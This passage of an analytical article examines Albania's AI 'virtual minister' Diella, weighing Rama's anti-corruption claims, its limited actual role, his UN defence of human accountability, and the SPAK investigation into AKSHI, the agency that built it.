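The Associated Press noted in its report on the sitting that the opposition did not explain how Diella would conceal corruption. The accusation could have meant at least two things. One is that if software handled the tenders, officials could blame it for a crooked result and nobody would answer for the money, which fits Noka's words. Another is that a friendly avatar could improve the government's image while officials went on stealing, which fits Bardhi's word "façade".

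### Rama's case for Diella

Rama presented Diella as part of a larger plan. He told parliament that EU membership by 2030 was "the headline of this mandate" and that using AI to promote good governance, fight corruption and speed up development would be "an undivided priority of all ministries and agencies". He expected Diella to "exert a decisive influence" on legislation and on the fight against corruption. He also said Albania was the only country in the region successfully using AI to align its laws with the EU's.

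The legislative part of this plan is fairly modest and doesn't require a virtual minister. A candidate country has to compare its laws with a huge body of EU law and rewrite them where they differ. Language models can plausibly save time on that, and officials and parliament can still check each draft.

The promise of tenders free of corruption was much bolder, but it addressed a real problem. The European Commission has repeatedly named corruption in procurement as a major obstacle to Albania's EU accession, as Tirana Times noted in an early article on Diella. Rama blames the problem on Albania being "a country of cousins", where it is hard to be completely fair, according to Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, a digest of a New York Times report from January 2026. An official who awards a contract may be related to a bidder or owe one a favour. Software has no such ties,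 and the government says that outsiders will be able to audit Diella's work.

This is a reasonable argument for trying AI in procurement, but it barely addresses who would control the system or write its criteria.

### What Diella has done since the speech

As of early December 2026, no report names a tender that Diella has assessed or decided. Its known work is still to help people use online public services and to appear on behalf of the government.

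In October 2025 the IT specialist Besmir Semanaj told DW that Diella was "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system". He thought AI could support government decisions if people trained and monitored it properly, but complained that outsiders did not know what data Diella relied on or who was responsible for maintaining it. The government had released no details about Diella's training data, code or supervisors.

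On 26 October Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 "children", meaning AI assistants for members of parliament, all connected to Diella. The governing Socialists held 83 seats, so the assistants were evidently for their members. Koha's and IntelliNews's 2026 reports on Diella's functions do not mention the assistants.

According to Koha, by January 2026 Diella was helping people apply for documents and appointments online without going through an official who might want a bribe. That is a small but real contribution against corruption. The same article says that Diella was expected "soon" to collect bids for government contracts and assess which bidder was best qualified. Yet it ends by citing experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations, who supposedly found that the AI ministry had already made tender decisions more efficient and impartial. Diella can hardly have improved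 decisions it was not yet helping to make. The English text is a translation of an Albanian summary of an English article, so a phrase such as "was meant to" could easily have been lost.

Diella had still not taken up the role in tenders seven months later. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that Diella would "eventually" help to monitor state purchases and evaluate bids, and that the government had not yet fully explained how.

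The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has since given target dates for AI in procurement generally. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated notice from the government's Media and Information Agency (MIA), gives the target as autumn of the following year. Ibrahimaj was speaking at a ceremony where the state's central purchasing body signed up for six months of technical support from the UN's project services office. In October 2026, the Albanian broadcaster Abc News reported in the headline of *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* that she had promised a start "within autumn". The two targets match if the notice dates from late 2025. Either way, the planned use of AI had not begun by early October 2026.

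In another video in November, Diella, still with the title of minister, presented a new model of centralised procurement meant to reduce bureaucracy and increase transparency, according to 24 ore's *“Më pak burokraci”- Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve*. Rama also announced a second virtual assistant, "Gjoni", which is due to join Diella in the new procurement system soon, as 24 ore's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reported. So the government is at least preparing to use Diella in procurement. But a spokesperson could also present a reform on video, and the presentation does not show that the system has evaluated a bid.

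The September decree also still stands, and the government still uses Diella's title. Anila Bisha had agreed to lend her likeness and voice to the assistant on e-Albania until December 2025. In 2026 she went to court, alleging that the government had used them for the virtual minister without her permission. The government denies this.

### Rama's defence at the United Nations

Rama defended Diella before the UN General Assembly on 25 September 2026, a year after the speech in parliament. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that he called Albania the first country to bring an AI tool into the structure of government. He said the aim was to make services more accessible, procedures more transparent and the state more accountable, not "to transfer sovereignty from people to machines".

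He then conceded much of what his opponents had argued. "No machine carries democratic legitimacy," he said, and no algorithm inherits constitutional responsibility. He said every decision that affects the public must have behind it a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be held accountable.

A year earlier, the avatar had asked members of parliament to judge it by its function and not its origin. At the UN, Rama said that a person has to stand behind a decision, which makes its origin matter again. The lawyer Sokol Hazizaj had made a similar point to DW, and the Constitutional Court held something similar two weeks after Rama spoke.

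If the government sticks to the principle that a named official is responsible for every contract, it answers Noka's charge that Diella would let Rama escape legal responsibility. The September decree already supports the same answer. But Rama originally promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible", and they would not be if somebody can bribe, threaten or be related to the responsible official. Diella might still make corruption harder to commit or easier to detect.

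### Whether it was a stunt and a distraction

The speech was certainly publicity. Rama introduced a recorded avatar as a minister in charge of work it was not doing, and fourteen months later there were still no reports of it doing that work. The "pregnancy" was publicity too. Jakes reported in the *New York Times* that Diella has also spoken at international conferences.

"Propaganda" is a fair word for the speech, because Rama told parliament that Diella was a member of the cabinet. Governments advertise their plans all the time, and he could say that a memorable figure gets people interested in a dull subject like procurement, but that defence would be stronger if he had presented Diella as a plan. "Fantasy" goes a little too far, because the assistant on e-Albania works and the procurement system is now in preparation.

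Fuga's distraction argument is harder to judge because it concerns both effect and intention. The video did distract to some extent. Foreign reports of the sitting led with the avatar rather than the programme, and the Democrats went on to fight a court case over Diella. But the video could not have displaced the debate without the opposition's protest and the majority's quick vote. The disorder also drew international attention to the lack of debate, which a government hoping for quiet approval would not have wanted.

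Fuga interpreted Rama's behaviour as intentional but offered no direct evidence of a plan. His account is also rather generous to the opposition, which chose to protest against the avatar.

Fuga also worried that Albanians were being told they no longer needed parliament to control the government because "pure intelligence can do it all". Rama rejected that idea in his statement at the UN, and the Socialist majority's decision to skip the debate did not depend on AI.

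### The investigation of AKSHI

The corruption accusation became more credible three months after the speech. On 16 December 2025 SPAK, the special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime, announced the results of an investigation into tenders at AKSHI, the agency that built and runs Diella. Eight people were among the accused, according to Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI*, which carries a report by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network.

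SPAK has examined 19 procurement procedures with a combined ceiling of about 5.9 billion lek, or €59 million. It suspects that a criminal group chose the winners in advance, inflated the value of tenders and steered millions of euros to companies connected with two businessmen, as Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) set out. The main suspects are:

- Mirlinda Karçanaj and Hava Delibashi, AKSHI's director and deputy director at the time. Prosecutors accuse them of violating procurement rules and cooperating with the group. Both went under house arrest.
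- Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj, the two businessmen. Prosecutors consider them the group's central figures and accuse them of crimes including money laundering, using violence to suppress competition and unlawfully depriving someone of liberty. Agasi had denied the allegations before the operation, Politiko's report noted.

Tirana Times reported in December 2025 that, according to SPAK, the suspects had used intimidation and violence to make rival companies withdraw their complaints about AKSHI tenders. In August 2026, IntelliNews, citing the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, reported that officials had allegedly received kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. It also reported that prosecutors suspect a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death unless he dropped his appeals against more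 than a dozen tenders.

Agasi and Beqiraj evaded arrest for months. French police caught Beqiraj on 24 July 2026 after he flew a light aircraft into restricted airspace near a nuclear power plant. Agasi was arrested in the Albanian port of Durrës on 26 August. A court approved the seizure of assets worth more than €40 million, though an appeals court later overturned part of the seizure SPAK had requested.

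The case has not reached trial. OCCRP found in August that the director, her deputy and two technology company owners faced charges but that prosecutors had indicted none of them. Koha's digest in January said the two officials had not been "formally charged", so the reports use "charged" differently. On 12 October 2026 Karçanaj spent more than three hours at SPAK. She now has to report there twice a month, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!*, which described an investigation still in progress. By then the investigation had led to house arrest for Vlora Hyseni, a former head of the state intelligence service, over her links to Agasi.

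Two other stories are easy to confuse with this case. Tirana Times reported that a portal called Pravda spread false information about Diella in the weeks before the SPAK operation, drawing mainly on pro-Kremlin Telegram accounts. Arben Ahmetaj, a former deputy prime minister, has accused Agasi of coordinating criminal groups on Rama's behalf. Tirana Times stressed that this accusation is separate from SPAK's case and has not been established.

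### What the investigation means for the corruption charge

Suspicion of AKSHI does not show that anyone used Diella to hide anything. OCCRP reports that the contracts for developing Diella are not among the suspect tenders. Diella also has no known contract-awarding role that a criminal could have exploited. The alleged scheme relied on threats and kickbacks.

Sula (2026) made the harshest version of the charge a few weeks after the operation. The article, *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, published in the French-language Courrier des Balkans, called Diella a smokescreen for a plan to embezzle funds. The reported allegations against AKSHI's managers do not include using Diella in this way. If Rama hoped the avatar would keep investigators away from the agency, it failed within three months. Bardhi's "façade" is more convincing as a criticism of the government's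 image. If SPAK is right, the managers of the agency that built Diella were helping to rig tenders while Rama was promising to make them incorruptible.

The case also exposes a practical weakness in Rama's plan, which is that automating the evaluation of bids would not prevent manipulation outside that step. Investigators suspect that officials wrote tender criteria to favour particular companies, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. An AI system that applied such criteria impartially would still pick the favoured company. It also would not detect that a competitor had dropped a complaint because of a threat.

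Whoever runs Diella could influence the data it receives, the instructions it follows and the records that auditors see. Audits would help only if the auditors were independent of AKSHI and had access to everything. That may be difficult because some of the agency's contracts under investigation went through procedures classified as state secrets.

Rama responded to the house arrests by saying "we have to wait and see". He can fairly say that SPAK, a state institution, investigated a government agency while he was in office. According to Koha, the European Commission's November 2025 report credited the special prosecutors with "positive results" against high-level corruption but still found corruption widespread in sensitive sectors. These results support the case for independent prosecutors more than the case for Diella, which had no reported part in uncovering the alleged scheme.
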